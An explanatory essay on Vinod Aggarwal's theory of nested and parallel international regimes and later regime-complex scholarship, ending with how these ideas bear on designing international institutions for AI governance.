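# Nested, parallel and overlapping regimes: Vinod Aggarwal's framework and the design of international AI institutions

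## 1983–1998: Aggarwal's account of how institutions are fitted together

In international relations, a nested institution works inside a broader institution and is expected to conform to its rules. Parallel institutions handle related but separate activities, and neither is subordinate to the other. Vinod Aggarwal, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, developed both ideas in studies of international trade and generalized them in 1998. Later scholars extended them to fields where many institutions operate and none has clear priority. Since 2020, the terms have appeared in debates over whether artificial intelligence (AI) should have one international body or many, though few contributors apply Aggarwal's framework directly. The framework also covers how states bargain when they want something new and older institutions already deal with part of the issue.

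The basic unit of Aggarwal's account is the regime. Stephen Krasner defined a regime in 1983 as the principles, norms, rules and decision procedures around which states' expectations converge in one area of international relations. Aggarwal and Dupont's *Collaboration and coordination in the global political economy* adopts this definition as its starting point. The standard example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar agreement on lowering trade barriers that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO). In a 1985 book, Aggarwal split Krasner's definition, calling the principles and norms the "meta-regime", the rules and procedures the "regime", and the two together the "institution". The split is useful because states can accept the norms of an existing institution and still write different rules for a particular sector. Krasner's wider sense of "regime" is still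 the usual one, and later writers on nesting mostly use the word that way.

### From a shock to a new institution

Aggarwal asked how states reconcile a new arrangement with the institutions they already have. His 1983 article and his 1985 book, *Liberal Protectionism*, dealt only with the textile trade. His curriculum vitae lists a research project called "Nested Institutions" for 1994 to 1996. In 1998 he edited *Institutional Designs for a Complex World* and set out the general scheme in its opening chapter, "Reconciling Multiple Institutions". He restated the scheme several times over the next twelve years in slightly different terms, so "parallel" institutions in one version are "horizontal" in another.

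*Northeast Asia* (Aggarwal, Koo and colleagues, 2008) adapts the account in the 1998 book. In this version, institutions stay in a rough equilibrium until an outside event, such as the end of the Cold War or the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, creates pressure for change. States then respond differently, depending partly on their international position, their domestic coalitions and the beliefs of their leaders, and partly on the existing institutions. Their responses also depend on the kind of good that cooperation would produce, above all on whether its makers can exclude outsiders from the benefits. *The Dynamics of Trade Liberalization* (Aggarwal, 2005) gives the example of the Tokyo Round of trade talks, where the major powers gave the benefits of certain codes, including those on subsidies and government procurement, only to countries that signed them. Design can therefore change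 the good itself, because countries that might have taken a free ride had to sign the codes to benefit.

States that decide to act can modify an old institution or create a new one. They often create a new one when modification has failed or looks hopeless. In the 1960s, for example, deep disagreements inside the GATT led to a second forum on trade, the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which poorer countries hoped would serve them better. Aggarwal and Dupont point out that an old institution with a new purpose may conflict with other institutions, just as a new one may, and that existing institutions influence the bargaining in both cases.

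States then decide how the institution will relate to existing ones. They can nest it under a broader institution, set it up in parallel, or leave it unconnected because its subject has little to do with that of any other. Aggarwal's 2005 list also includes overlapping institutions, which may place conflicting obligations on their members. Later theorists focused mainly on these.

The last element is issue linkage, the joining of two issues in one negotiation or institution. Linkage is substantive when the parties believe the issues are causally connected, and tactical when one party joins them only to gain leverage. For example, a government makes a substantive link if it ties trade talks to exchange rates because it thinks devaluations undo tariff cuts. It makes a tactical link if it ties the talks to an unrelated quarrel because its partner needs the trade deal. The distinction goes back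 to Ernst Haas, whose 1980 article *Why Collaborate?* examined how changing knowledge leads governments to redefine and link issues.

In *Next Steps for APEC*, slides for a talk in Tokyo, Aggarwal (2010) combined each of the two kinds of linkage with each of the two kinds of placement. APEC is the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank are the two lending institutions that governments planned at Bretton Woods in 1944.

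| Placement | Substantive linkage | Tactical linkage |
|---|---|---|
| Nested | Stable and compatible. Example: APEC and the WTO | Contingent; a change in power can lead to independence or conflict. Example: the UN Security Council and General Assembly |
| Parallel | Stable link between related issues. Example: the IMF and the World Bank | Contingent; a change in power can lead to independence. Example: the GATT and UNCTAD |

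For the unconnected case Aggarwal gave the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union.

In this scheme, an arrangement's durability depends on why its members linked the issues, not only on how the institutions are placed. A hierarchy that rests on one party's leverage lasts about as long as that leverage. The two kinds of linkage are hard to tell apart, because a government pressing for advantage has every reason to present its demand as a matter of cause and effect. Aggarwal illustrates the categories with examples but offers no way to measure them.

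### Textiles under the GATT

Aggarwal's model case of nesting is textiles and clothing. The US executive branch faced pressure from domestic producers for protection and from abroad to keep the American market open. In Aggarwal and Dupont's account, it responded by promoting a separate regime for the sector under GATT auspices. This regime was first the Long Term Arrangement on Cotton Textiles and later the Multifibre Arrangement (MFA), which set country-by-country quotas on exports from less developed to industrialised economies.

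Quotas of this kind discriminated against developing countries and so departed from GATT norms. But those norms still constrained the negotiators, who adapted the most-favoured-nation norm, under which a country extends to all its partners the best treatment it gives to any. Under the adapted norm, developed countries were to treat all developing countries alike. Aggarwal and Dupont describe this as a high degree of conformity with the GATT, which is fair, though the conformity was not complete. American officials could also use the MFA at home to keep textile and clothing interests from pressing for still more protection.

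Cold War security formed a further layer above trade. *Nested Institutions*, a handbook chapter by Blavoukos and Bourantonis on organisations embedded in broader ones, draws on Aggarwal's studies of 1983 and 1985 to describe how security concerns restrained Western governments that might otherwise have been much tougher on textile exporters. The West wanted the allegiance of developing countries, so it accommodated some of their requests on trade. American concessions to Japan followed the same pattern. Rich countries' willingness to settle for less than they could have extracted makes sense when the textile regime is seen as part of the trade system, and the trade system as part of a wider contest for allies. It would be puzzling if the textile negotiations were considered alone.

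A regional institution can also be nested within a global one. When governments founded APEC in 1989, they worried about undermining the GATT and adopted what they called "open regionalism", meaning that countries outside the group could share in any liberalisation within it. They could have justified a closed bloc under the GATT's Article 24, which permitted free trade areas and customs unions, but they preferred an institution that complemented the GATT. The founders, rather than any GATT official, placed APEC under the agreement through the rules they chose.

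### Parallel pairs

The postwar trade and monetary institutions were related differently. Their founders remembered the 1930s, when countries hurt one another by devaluing their currencies and closing their markets. They saw the two problems as connected but gave them to separate institutions. The IMF was to promote fixed exchange rates, and the GATT was to promote freer trade. Neither had to take its rules from the other, but each depended on the other's success. A tariff cut, for example, is worth little to an exporter if the importing country then devalues its currency.

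Western Europe had a similar pair in the 1950s. The European Coal and Steel Community dealt with economic cooperation, while the Western European Union was an attempt to coordinate defence. Aggarwal and Dupont note that the economic body had important security implications, so the two were separate in their assigned tasks more than in their consequences.

A division of labour can also break down in practice. The IMF was supposed to lend for short-term balance-of-payments trouble and the World Bank for longer-term development, but Aggarwal concedes that they have not always kept to this. When tasks conflict, a member of nested institutions can appeal to the broader set of rules, but parallel institutions have no such rules and must renegotiate the boundary between them.

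### When states choose to nest

Aggarwal expects this choice to depend on salience, meaning how much an issue matters to the states concerned. In the 2005 paper he argues that if a narrow issue has low salience relative to the broader arrangement, states will try hard to nest the new institution, even if the issues have no clear substantive connection. He also expects nesting when broader external threats are serious. In their summary of the 1998 volume, Blavoukos and Bourantonis say that states prefer parallel institutions for high-salience issues, and they describe such institutions as more insulated and independent.

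When an issue has low salience, a government that values the trading system as a whole will not damage it for the sake of one sector, and nesting helps limit the damage in advance. The reasoning for high-salience issues has to be partly inferred from the word "insulated", which suggests that governments do not want the rules for an important issue to depend on an institution that they built for another purpose and whose other members may have other priorities.

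Salience has to be relative if the condition is to fit Aggarwal's own best case. Textiles mattered to American manufacturers and the politicians who heard from them, but they were minor beside the GATT and the Cold War alliances. Defining salience this way saves the condition but makes it harder to test, because an analyst who knows that an institution ended up nested can always conclude that its issue must have mattered less. A proper test would rank the issues before the states made their choice. The condition also has an awkward consequence when combined with the 2010 table. If states nest a low-salience issue without believing in any causal connection, the link is probably tactical, and Aggarwal expects tactical links to come under strain when power shifts.

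### Does nesting stabilise an institution?

Steven Weber's chapter in the 1998 volume is evidence that it can. The European Monetary System (EMS) tied members' currencies together in a grid of parities, with short-term lending among members to help defend them. A crisis in 1992 and 1993 nearly destroyed it. France and Germany had plausible alternatives, such as floating their currencies or moving quickly to a monetary union of their own, and some might have served them better in the short run. According to Blavoukos and Bourantonis, Weber found that the two governments cooperated to save the EMS because its collapse would have endangered the Maastricht Treaty and the planned Economic and Monetary Union. A substantive link nested the EMS deep within European integration, and this prevented a total collapse.

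The mechanism is plausible and matches the textile case, in which governments accepted a worse result in the narrower regime to protect the broader one. But France and Germany wanted monetary union for reasons of their own and might have defended the parities even under a much looser arrangement. A single crisis cannot show how much of their restraint came from the institutional structure and how much from that goal.

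Beverly Crawford's chapter in the same volume describes a failure of European institutions that she called an "empty nest". After the Cold War, several of them had some claim to deal with security, but none had clear authority over the rest. When Yugoslavia broke up, members of the European Union (EU) first tried to use their new common foreign and security policy. Other institutions became involved as that effort faltered, and the division of labour that emerged could not cope with the war in Bosnia.

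The two chapters' cases differ in both hierarchy and agreement. The governments in the currency crisis had a hierarchy of institutions, a treaty and a common project, while those dealing with the war in Bosnia had no hierarchy and no shared understanding of the problem. The pair therefore fits Aggarwal's claim that substantive linkage makes nesting stable, but it does not show that a hierarchy would have helped governments that disagreed about the war itself.

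### Two senses of "nested", and a working test

"Nested" has two easily confused meanings. It can mean that a body is housed in a larger organisation, which may give it offices, staff or administrative services, or that the rules of a broader institution bind it. Aggarwal's argument concerns the second meaning. The Global Mechanism of the UN's effort against desertification, for which Aggarwal worked as a consultant in 1999, was housed in the International Fund for Agricultural Development in Rome. Being housed there does not establish whether the Fund's rules governed the Mechanism's decisions. APEC, by contrast, has its own secretariat, but its founders shaped its trade policy to fit the GATT.

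One institution can also be bound by another to different degrees. Blavoukos and Bourantonis call it "incomplete nesting" when the two institutions' rules agree on some issues and differ on others. A simple label hides this, so the following three questions break the relation into parts. They are a working test drawn from the cases above and are not part of Aggarwal's framework.

1. If the rules of the two institutions conflict, whose rules prevail?
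2. Who settles the conflict?
3. Who controls the membership and budget of the narrower body?

The answer to the first question determines the classification, because nesting means conforming to the broader rules. Two bodies are parallel if neither set of rules prevails and their tasks are related but separate. The other two questions help to judge how firmly a nested body is bound to the broader institution.

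The EU's relation to the United Nations shows why the second question matters. In 2001 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 on terrorist funding. The European Commission and the Council of Ministers pushed to implement it quickly. But in a number of cases the European Court of Justice stressed the autonomy of the European legal order and put that order's quasi-constitutional rights ahead of the Security Council's demands. Blavoukos and Bourantonis regard the EU's legal order as nested in that of the UN. If so, the nesting was loose, because the EU had a court that could decline to defer to the Security Council.

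Money and personnel can also loosen the relation. Blavoukos and Bourantonis report that the EU has practically stopped contributing troops directly to UN peacekeeping missions since it began deploying its own forces in 2003. This left the UN with its formal primacy but fewer means to act on it.

All three questions apply to a pair of institutions, so the answers for one institution can differ depending on its partner. The European Coal and Steel Community was parallel to the Western European Union but conflicted with the GATT. Article 24 of the GATT required free trade areas and customs unions to cover "substantially all trade", while the Community covered two products. Czechoslovakia challenged the Community on those grounds, and Aggarwal recounts that its members had to obtain a GATT waiver.

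## 2004–2023: from nesting to regime complexes without a hierarchy

The members of the European Coal and Steel Community sought a waiver because they accepted that GATT rules bound them, but in many fields governments have never agreed whose rules come first. Raustiala and Victor studied this situation in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004). They cited Aggarwal's 1985 textile study as work on hierarchical regimes, but thought its theoretical implications were limited because one international agreement rarely ranks above another.

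Raustiala and Victor studied the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and plant genes. For most of history these were open to everyone. As biotechnology raised their value, companies wanted patents on improved plants, while developing countries wanted control over wild ones and a share of the profits. The relevant rules came from five institutions: a 1961 convention on plant breeders' rights, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), an international network of crop research centres, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. These are overlapping institutions, meaning that they are independent but share some members or subject matter, so their rules can conflict without any of them having priority. Raustiala and Victor called the set a regime complex.

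Negotiators in a regime complex start with rules that already exist. When the TRIPS negotiators took up plants in the late 1980s, breeders' rights were already in force, and a 1983 FAO text had declared all plant genetic resources the common heritage of mankind. Unable to agree, the negotiators required governments to protect plant varieties either by patents or by some other effective system, and postponed the dispute to a review four years later. By contrast, the governments that wrote the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer faced no earlier rules on the chemicals concerned and could set precise limits and dates.

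Conflicts then concentrate where regimes meet. Negotiators try to contain them with savings clauses, which mark the boundary between a new treaty and older ones, or by writing broad rules and working out their meaning in practice. Shared membership does not prevent such conflicts. Raustiala and Victor found that the biodiversity convention and the WTO had diverging rules on intellectual property, even though broadly the same governments belong to both. Environment ministries dominated the biodiversity talks, while trade ministries dominated those at the WTO. Ranking one treaty above the other would have decided which ministries prevailed, but it would not have brought their views closer.

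### Defining regime complexity

In *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009), Alter and Meunier defined international regime complexity as the presence of "nested, partially overlapping, and parallel international regimes that are not hierarchically ordered". Their three-part phrase differs from Aggarwal's 1998 contrast between nested and parallel institutions.

The definition can describe regimes as both nested and unranked without contradiction if it means that the set as a whole has no hierarchy. A nested institution is expected to conform to a broader one, but there may be nothing that ranks either against a third. Alter and Meunier doubt that ranking matters much even within a nested pair, because international law sets no default order among treaties. They conclude that the type of connection between regimes is "probably not causally salient" and that scholars should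 study how the mass of rules changes the behaviour of governments and other actors.

Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, treat the absence of hierarchy as the key feature and leave the words "nested" and "parallel" out of their definition. Governments sometimes assert a ranking, as in Article 103 of the UN Charter, which places the Charter above other treaties. But the EU's Court of Justice claims priority for European law and human rights obligations, and there is no agreed way to choose between these claims. This line of work challenges Aggarwal, who expected an institution's placement to affect its stability.

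### The banana dispute

Bananas made up only 0.03 per cent of transatlantic trade, but the dispute over Europe's banana imports lasted about a decade. Alter and Meunier (2006), in *Nested and overlapping regimes in the transatlantic banana trade dispute*, trace it to commitments that European governments could not easily keep at the same time. The Single European Act of 1986 called for a single market by the end of 1992, which meant one import policy for bananas. Under the Lomé Convention, the same governments had promised favourable access to African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, most of them former colonies. Their GATT obligations also covered other developing countries. Germany also had a protocol to the 1957 Treaty of Rome that let it import Latin American bananas duty-free.

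Europe responded with a system of banana import quotas, in force from July 1993. Lomé countries could export 857,000 tons tariff-free. Other foreign suppliers, mostly Latin American, shared a quota of two million tons at a 20 per cent tariff and paid 170 per cent on anything above it. Banana prices in Germany rose by 63 per cent in 1994.

Opponents had already begun to move between forums. Five Latin American countries won a GATT ruling in 1993 against the old national policies and another in January 1994 against the new system. The European side was able to block both because adoption required consensus. In March 1994 the EU offered the complainants a larger quota and a lower tariff if they dropped further action, and four of the five accepted. Germany went to the European Court of Justice, which ruled in October 1994 that it did not have to consider GATT rules except in special circumstances.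 German importers tried their national courts, which showed some sympathy at first but later withdrew it.

The WTO opened in 1995 with a dispute procedure that a losing party could no longer block. The United States, lobbied by the fruit company Chiquita, brought a complaint against the EU, joined by Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico and Ecuador. In 1997 the WTO panel accepted the tariff preference for Lomé countries, for which the EU had a waiver, but ruled against the quota system. The EU revised the system but kept quotas, and the United States put 100 per cent tariffs on $192 million of European goods. In April 2001 the EU agreed to use only tariffs by 2006.

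The EU's trade policy was nested in world trade rules, but Blavoukos and Bourantonis use the dispute to show the effects of an unclear hierarchy between the two. Before 1995 the losing side could veto a GATT ruling. European courts would not enforce world trade rules within the EU, and governments had never settled whether a member state's duty to the EU came before its duty to the WTO. A party that lost in one forum could therefore take much the same complaint to another, where the earlier result was not binding.

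Alter and Meunier test their explanation by imagining the dispute with each layer removed. Without the single market, countries would probably have kept their old import policies, which the Lomé waiver would have made lawful. Without Lomé, the EU would have had no promise of preferential access to protect. Without the WTO, the United States would probably have stayed out. They acknowledge that this reasoning is speculative. Organised interests also explain part of the history, since importers with quota licences profited from high European prices and resisted change, while Chiquita had invested heavily in the expectation of an open market. Still, the settlement came only after governments had given up their veto over rulings, which suggests that the firmness of nesting did matter, even if participants could infer little from the label "nested" about who would win.

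### How forum shopping works, and for whom

Forum shopping means choosing, leaving or creating institutions to improve the chance of getting the outcome one wants. It requires at least two institutions that have a plausible claim to the issue and differ in membership, procedure, enforcement or the ministries that attend. A government frames the issue to suit the forum it picks, for example as conservation in one and as trade in another. Its opponents can then seek a contrary decision elsewhere.

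Alter and Meunier use the term more narrowly, to mean the search for one favourable decision. They call it regime shifting when governments work through other forums to change the wider system of rules, and strategic inconsistency when governments create a contradictory rule in one forum to weaken a rule in another.

The evidence on who gains from regime complexity is mixed. Daniel Drezner, who wrote the concluding essay for Alter and Meunier's symposium, argues that it may favour the powerful, who can pay for lawyers and experts to follow many negotiations. The history of plant patents partly supports him, because the United States moved intellectual property into trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in return. But Laurence Helfer describes how developing countries that had been outmanoeuvred in the WTO turned to bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO). They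 then used the resulting statements in the WTO to secure more flexibility, though not a fundamental change in TRIPS. A poor country can also gain if it has enough allies in one forum. Christina Davis suspects that governments have a real choice of forum less often than scholars imagine.

Several institutions can also achieve things that a single one cannot. Henning and Pratt (2021), in *Hierarchy and Differentiation in International Regime Complexes*, credit Keohane and Victor with the argument that complexes are more flexible, Judith Kelley with the argument that they can be more legitimate, and Lesage and Van de Graaf with the argument about expertise. Kelley, writing about election monitoring, suggests that fewer governments might have admitted observers if the UN had become the leading monitor, and that several organisations bring more resources and a way round deadlock. She also found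 that the monitors competed for publicity and crowded into capital cities, where the journalists were, and that some governments used the monitors' conflicting reports to defend suspect elections.

### Hierarchy and differentiation

Henning and Pratt explain such mixed results by differences between regime complexes. They drop the absence of hierarchy from the definition of a complex and treat hierarchy as something that varies. They compare complexes on two dimensions. The first is authority, the extent to which institutions accept another's right to set rules or direct common work. The second is differentiation, the extent to which institutions divide up tasks or regions instead of offering substitutes for one another. Authority makes conflicting rules less likely, and differentiation leaves a dissatisfied government with fewer alternative institutions to turn to.

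| | Hierarchical | Non-hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiated | Strong policy adjustment by states; little forum shopping; hard to change. Example: financial regulation | Intermediate adjustment; dissatisfied states tend to create new institutions. Example: climate change |
| Undifferentiated | Intermediate adjustment; dissatisfied states tend to shift to another existing institution. Example: peacekeeping | Weak adjustment; much forum shopping; states both shift and create institutions. Example: biodiversity |

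Companion studies published with the final version in 2023 covered eight complexes, and their findings mostly matched these expectations. Euro-area crisis lending was an exception. The institutions involved had neither a hierarchy nor a clear division of labour, but states adjusted more than the scheme predicts, apparently because governments had pushed the institutions to collaborate.

Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because governments that agree with one another are more likely both to build a clear hierarchy and to follow its rules. Henning and Pratt answer that many years can pass between the design of a complex and its effects, so institutions may constrain governments whose aims have since changed. Their scheme returns to Aggarwal's interest in how institutions are placed relative to one another, and applies it to whole sets of institutions as well as to pairs.

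### Spillovers and the choice to integrate

In 2012, Tana Johnson and Johannes Urpelainen argued that negative spillovers, the harmful effects that cooperation on one issue has on another, encourage states to put both issues under one regime. When separate regimes would harm each other, states gain by deciding the two issues together. Positive spillovers do not encourage integration, because states already get the benefit without the trouble of combining the regimes.

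In an example with invented numbers, two bodies each choose between a strict rule, worth 10 on their own issue, and a moderate rule, worth 7. Combining the bodies carries a penalty of 2.

- With negative spillovers, each strict rule also takes 5 from the other issue. Separate bodies both choose strict rules, for a total of 10. A combined body would choose two moderate rules, worth 14, which leaves 12 after the cost of combining.
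- With positive spillovers, each strict rule adds 5 to the other issue. Separate bodies again choose strict rules, for a total of 30. A combined body would do the same, and states would be left with 28.

The asymmetry holds only if each body has enough reason to act alone. If a strict rule were worth only 6 on its own issue, separate bodies would both choose moderate rules, for a total of 14. With positive spillovers, two strict rules would yield 22. Combining the bodies would subtract 2, leaving 20, so integration would still be better.

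Aggarwal's salience condition is about how much a narrow issue matters relative to the broader arrangement, whereas Johnson and Urpelainen look at whether cooperation on one issue helps or harms the other. Textiles fit both accounts, since quotas in that minor sector could damage the wider trading system. If both issues were important and one seriously harmed the other, Aggarwal would expect parallel institutions, while Johnson and Urpelainen would expect integration. Integration also goes further than nesting, which keeps the narrower institution in existence.

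### Mixing formal and informal bodies

Early studies of regime complexes dealt mainly with treaties and formal intergovernmental organisations. Abbott and Faude (2021), in *Hybrid institutional complexes in global governance*, argue that in most fields these now operate alongside informal groups of states such as the G20, networks of national regulators, public–private partnerships and private standard-setters. They cite counts showing that, over about three decades, the number of regulators' networks grew from 25 to 141 and the number of public–private partnerships from 63 to 435. Their main examples of hybrid complexes include climate change, global health and cyberspace, and they mention AI governance in a footnote.

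They expect a hybrid complex to contain less conflict than one made up only of treaty organisations, because different kinds of bodies tend to do different work. In global health, the WHO sets norms for states, networks of regulators strengthen the oversight of medicines, and partnerships finance and deliver vaccines. An informal hierarchy can also develop. Many private carbon-offset schemes recognise the rules of the UN climate regime, and the Fair Labor Association, a private body, incorporates International Labour Organization standards into its voluntary code. The International Labour Organization in turn largely defers to private bodies on voluntary standards for business.

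Abbott and Faude list three benefits, each with a matching risk. Different bodies can handle the parts of a problem that suit them, governments and private actors can join the bodies whose burdens and obligations they accept, and the division of labour makes coordination easier. But bodies may take on work they are poorly suited to, or cause confusion by acting separately. Those that closely resemble the treaty organisations may add to overlap and rivalry. Informal bodies may also weaken existing treaties or reduce the incentive to negotiate new ones.

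Climate policy shows why this last risk is hard to measure. The United States set up small clubs of states that resisted strong UN limits on emissions. Abbott and Faude consider bypassing an institution in this way more common and less harmful than challenging it directly, and it can keep some cooperation going when larger talks are stuck. But a government that can point to its work in a club has less reason to accept a binding treaty, and nobody can observe the treaty it would otherwise have signed.

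## 2020–2025: the argument over one AI body or many

The choice between one large AI institution and several smaller ones became practical in 2018, when Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States blocked the proposal in the G7 in 2019, and negotiations moved to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of other international regimes. They defined centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. By this measure, trade is highly centralised under the WTO, and environmental policy is much less so.

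All three had co-written a 2019 submission to a UN panel that called for specialised, centralised AI agencies. In 2020 they took no position on what form centralisation should take and set out its costs and benefits in the abstract. They draw their theory from the literature on fragmentation and regime complexes. None of their 50 references is to Aggarwal, and they do not treat whether an AI body should sit under or beside a broader institution as a separate choice.

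### Six considerations from other regimes

Political power and efficiency are arguments for a central body. The WTO is the main example of such power. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental agreements have no comparable centre, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are an example of the problems this causes. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of HFCs in place of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although HFCs strongly warm the climate. Governments did not agree to phase them down until the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

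Both examples offer mixed evidence. The WTO's influence over other treaties protected trade rules but deprived environmental negotiators of a useful tool. Governments eventually dealt with HFCs by amending the ozone treaty, without merging the ozone and climate regimes. A central body would have acted sooner only if those governments had been willing to agree sooner within it.

The efficiency argument matters most to participants with small budgets. Hundreds of environmental agreements, many with their own meetings, reports and secretariats, have produced what lawyers call treaty congestion. Cihon and colleagues saw the same problem starting in AI, where simultaneous meetings around the world strained civil society groups and each organisation needed its own machine-learning experts, who were scarce.

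They argue against centralisation on the grounds that large institutions are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries needed 8 months to negotiate a 26 per cent cut in tariffs under the GATT. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to achieve a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. The tariff comparison is only suggestive, because the Uruguay Round also covered services, farm trade and intellectual property, and it created the WTO. Its length shows that having many parties and many subjects slows negotiations, a delay that an AI body with a narrow mandate could partly avoid.

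Central institutions can also be brittle. The International Labour Organization had great difficulty reforming its rule-making in the 1990s, and critics accused the WHO of giving in to corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. Lobbyists can focus on a single body, but a fragmented system also favours those who can afford to attend every forum. Cihon and colleagues conclude that brittleness depends mostly on design, and they suggest remedies such as sunset clauses and periodic renegotiation.

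A central body also has to trade off wide membership against strict rules. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change limited its legal obligations so that the US president could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later withdrew anyway. Smaller arrangements can sometimes avoid this trade-off. Some scholars credit a US-led climate partnership in the Asia-Pacific with winning voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

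The record on forum shopping is mixed. Rich countries moved intellectual property from UNCTAD to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners and sympathetic governments used the same tactic to move landmine negotiations out of a slow UN weapons forum, which led to the Ottawa Treaty banning landmines. The record on policy coordination is also mixed. A central body can provide coordination, but it can also develop without one, as when the GATT and many smaller trade agreements coalesced into the WTO over decades.

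Cihon and colleagues reached two conclusions. A well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but a bad one could lock in something worse than fragmentation. And because fragmentation would probably persist for the time being, someone should monitor whether the existing bodies were organising themselves or falling short. They proposed three things to track:

- conflict, or how far the bodies' rules and principles contradict one another
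- coordination, or whether the bodies are taking steps to complement one another
- catalyst, or whether the regime complex is filling gaps in governance by itself

The methods would include expert surveys, analysis of citations between institutions, and software that searches official texts for contradictions. The OECD's AI observatory or a UN coordinating board could review the results. The proposal sets no threshold at which poor results would justify centralising. A companion article, *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), weighs the considerations in much the same way.

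Johannes Geith and colleagues provided some evidence on coordination in 2025 by mapping more than a hundred AI institutions. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a study of a body that China has proposed. They describe a field that has no hierarchy, is concentrated in Europe and divides up functions only weakly. Henning and Pratt did not classify AI, but in their scheme the lack of hierarchy combined with a weak division of functions produces the most forum shopping and the least change in what governments do.

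### How Maas analyses an AI regime

Maas developed the argument in his 2021 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, which he later expanded into an open-access book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). Regime complexity is one of its three main lenses, alongside the social changes AI brings and its effects on international law.

Maas analyses an AI regime in five steps. He examines its origins and political viability, maps its topology and organisation, follows its evolution towards fragmentation or integration, assesses the effects on its effectiveness and legitimacy, and then looks for strategies to make it more effective, resilient and coherent. Aggarwal's terms would fit in the mapping step. Rayón-Viña (2026) writes in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* that interactions between institutions can leave gaps or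 produce conflict, loose cooperation or mutual reinforcement. Maas prefers a system with many centres because he thinks it can adapt to fast technical change.

Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, objects that institutional design cannot be separated from power. Maas often writes about what "we" should do, but governments and AI companies hold different kinds of power and may have little reason to use it for a common end. The objection applies to the whole debate, since listing the advantages of centralisation does not show who has both the means and the motive to centralise. Cihon and colleagues conceded part of this in 2020, when they warned that the underlying problem might be geopolitical and that a new institution might only add another layer to it.

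### Nesting and centralisation are different choices

In slides for a 2024 talk, *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Maas listed the choice between existing and new instruments separately from the choice between one organisation and many. Aggarwal's framework adds a further choice, whether a new institution should be nested or parallel. Nesting concerns whose rules each body must follow, which is a separate question from how many bodies govern AI.

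Centralisation and nesting can vary independently. AI governance could be fragmented yet fully nested, with military AI under a weapons convention, AI in aircraft under the International Civil Aviation Organization and trade in AI products under the WTO. It could also be centralised without being nested, if a single AI agency stood parallel to the trade and security regimes. These examples apply Aggarwal's terms to AI, which he did not do himself.

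A frontier safety body would address the risks from the most capable AI models. In this example, governments let it set testing standards and inspect developers. The table applies the working test's three questions to three possible placements for the body.

| | Under the UN | Under the OECD | On its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose rules prevail? | The UN Charter's, and the General Assembly's if the body is one of its organs | The OECD Council's | Those of its own treaty, with no agreed priority over trade or security rules |
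| Who settles conflicts? | The Assembly or the Security Council, depending on the issue | The Council, by consensus | Nobody, unless the treaty provides a procedure |
| Who controls membership and budget? | UN members for an Assembly organ; its own members for a specialised agency | Mainly OECD governments | The states that join |

Under the UN, the body could include every country with a serious AI industry, but how tightly it was nested would depend on its legal form. An organ of the General Assembly answers to the Assembly, while a specialised agency such as the International Civil Aviation Organization has its own treaty, members and budget, so the UN has less control over it. In either case, any permanent member of the Security Council, including the United States and China, could veto an attempt to enforce the body's findings through the Council.

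The OECD offers expertise and a smaller group of countries that already agree on some AI principles. There is also a precedent: in 1974, governments created the International Energy Agency within the OECD and gave it its own governing board. But China is not an OECD member, so an AI body there would have no direct authority over some of the leading developers.

An independent body could be designed around the states that matter most for frontier AI. Aggarwal's salience condition supports this design for governments that see AI as vital to their security. However, the founders would themselves have to negotiate the body's boundaries with the trade and security regimes. Johnson and Urpelainen's argument would instead support integration if safety and trade rules seriously undermined each other.

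Under any of these arrangements, the body would centralise frontier safety only if other institutions left the subject to it. Those institutions would still handle issues such as labour, privacy and autonomous weapons.

### The case for many bodies

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expected a regime complex and gave three reasons for it in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). First, AI requires several kinds of work at once, including scientific assessment, common standards, access for poorer countries and collective security, and these suit a division of labour. Second, separate bodies can have different members. Third, they can make progress through voluntary agreements while binding treaties remain out of reach.

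Klein and Patrick acknowledge that such a system may be incoherent and may encourage rival states to set up competing bodies. To address the incoherence, they propose that governments negotiate shared principles from the outset. This is the weakest part of their argument, since they expect several bodies partly because governments disagree. If governments can agree on principles specific enough to prevent conflict, they may also be able to agree on a stronger institution, but if they can agree only on vague principles, the conflicts will continue.

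*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) describes the existing arrangements as a weak regime complex and argues for strengthening it. Part of their evidence of weakness is that all 193 UNESCO member states adopted its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, but by 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO on the tools for carrying it out. They propose aligning the institutions' goals, improving information-sharing and creating ways to resolve conflicts. They also suggest that the OECD could serve as a stopgap source of expertise on economic and social questions. Because many countries see the OECD as a club of rich and mainly European states, the G20 could delegate specific projects to it. In Aggarwal's terms, this would nest the OECD's work on those projects, but not the OECD itself, within the broader G20.

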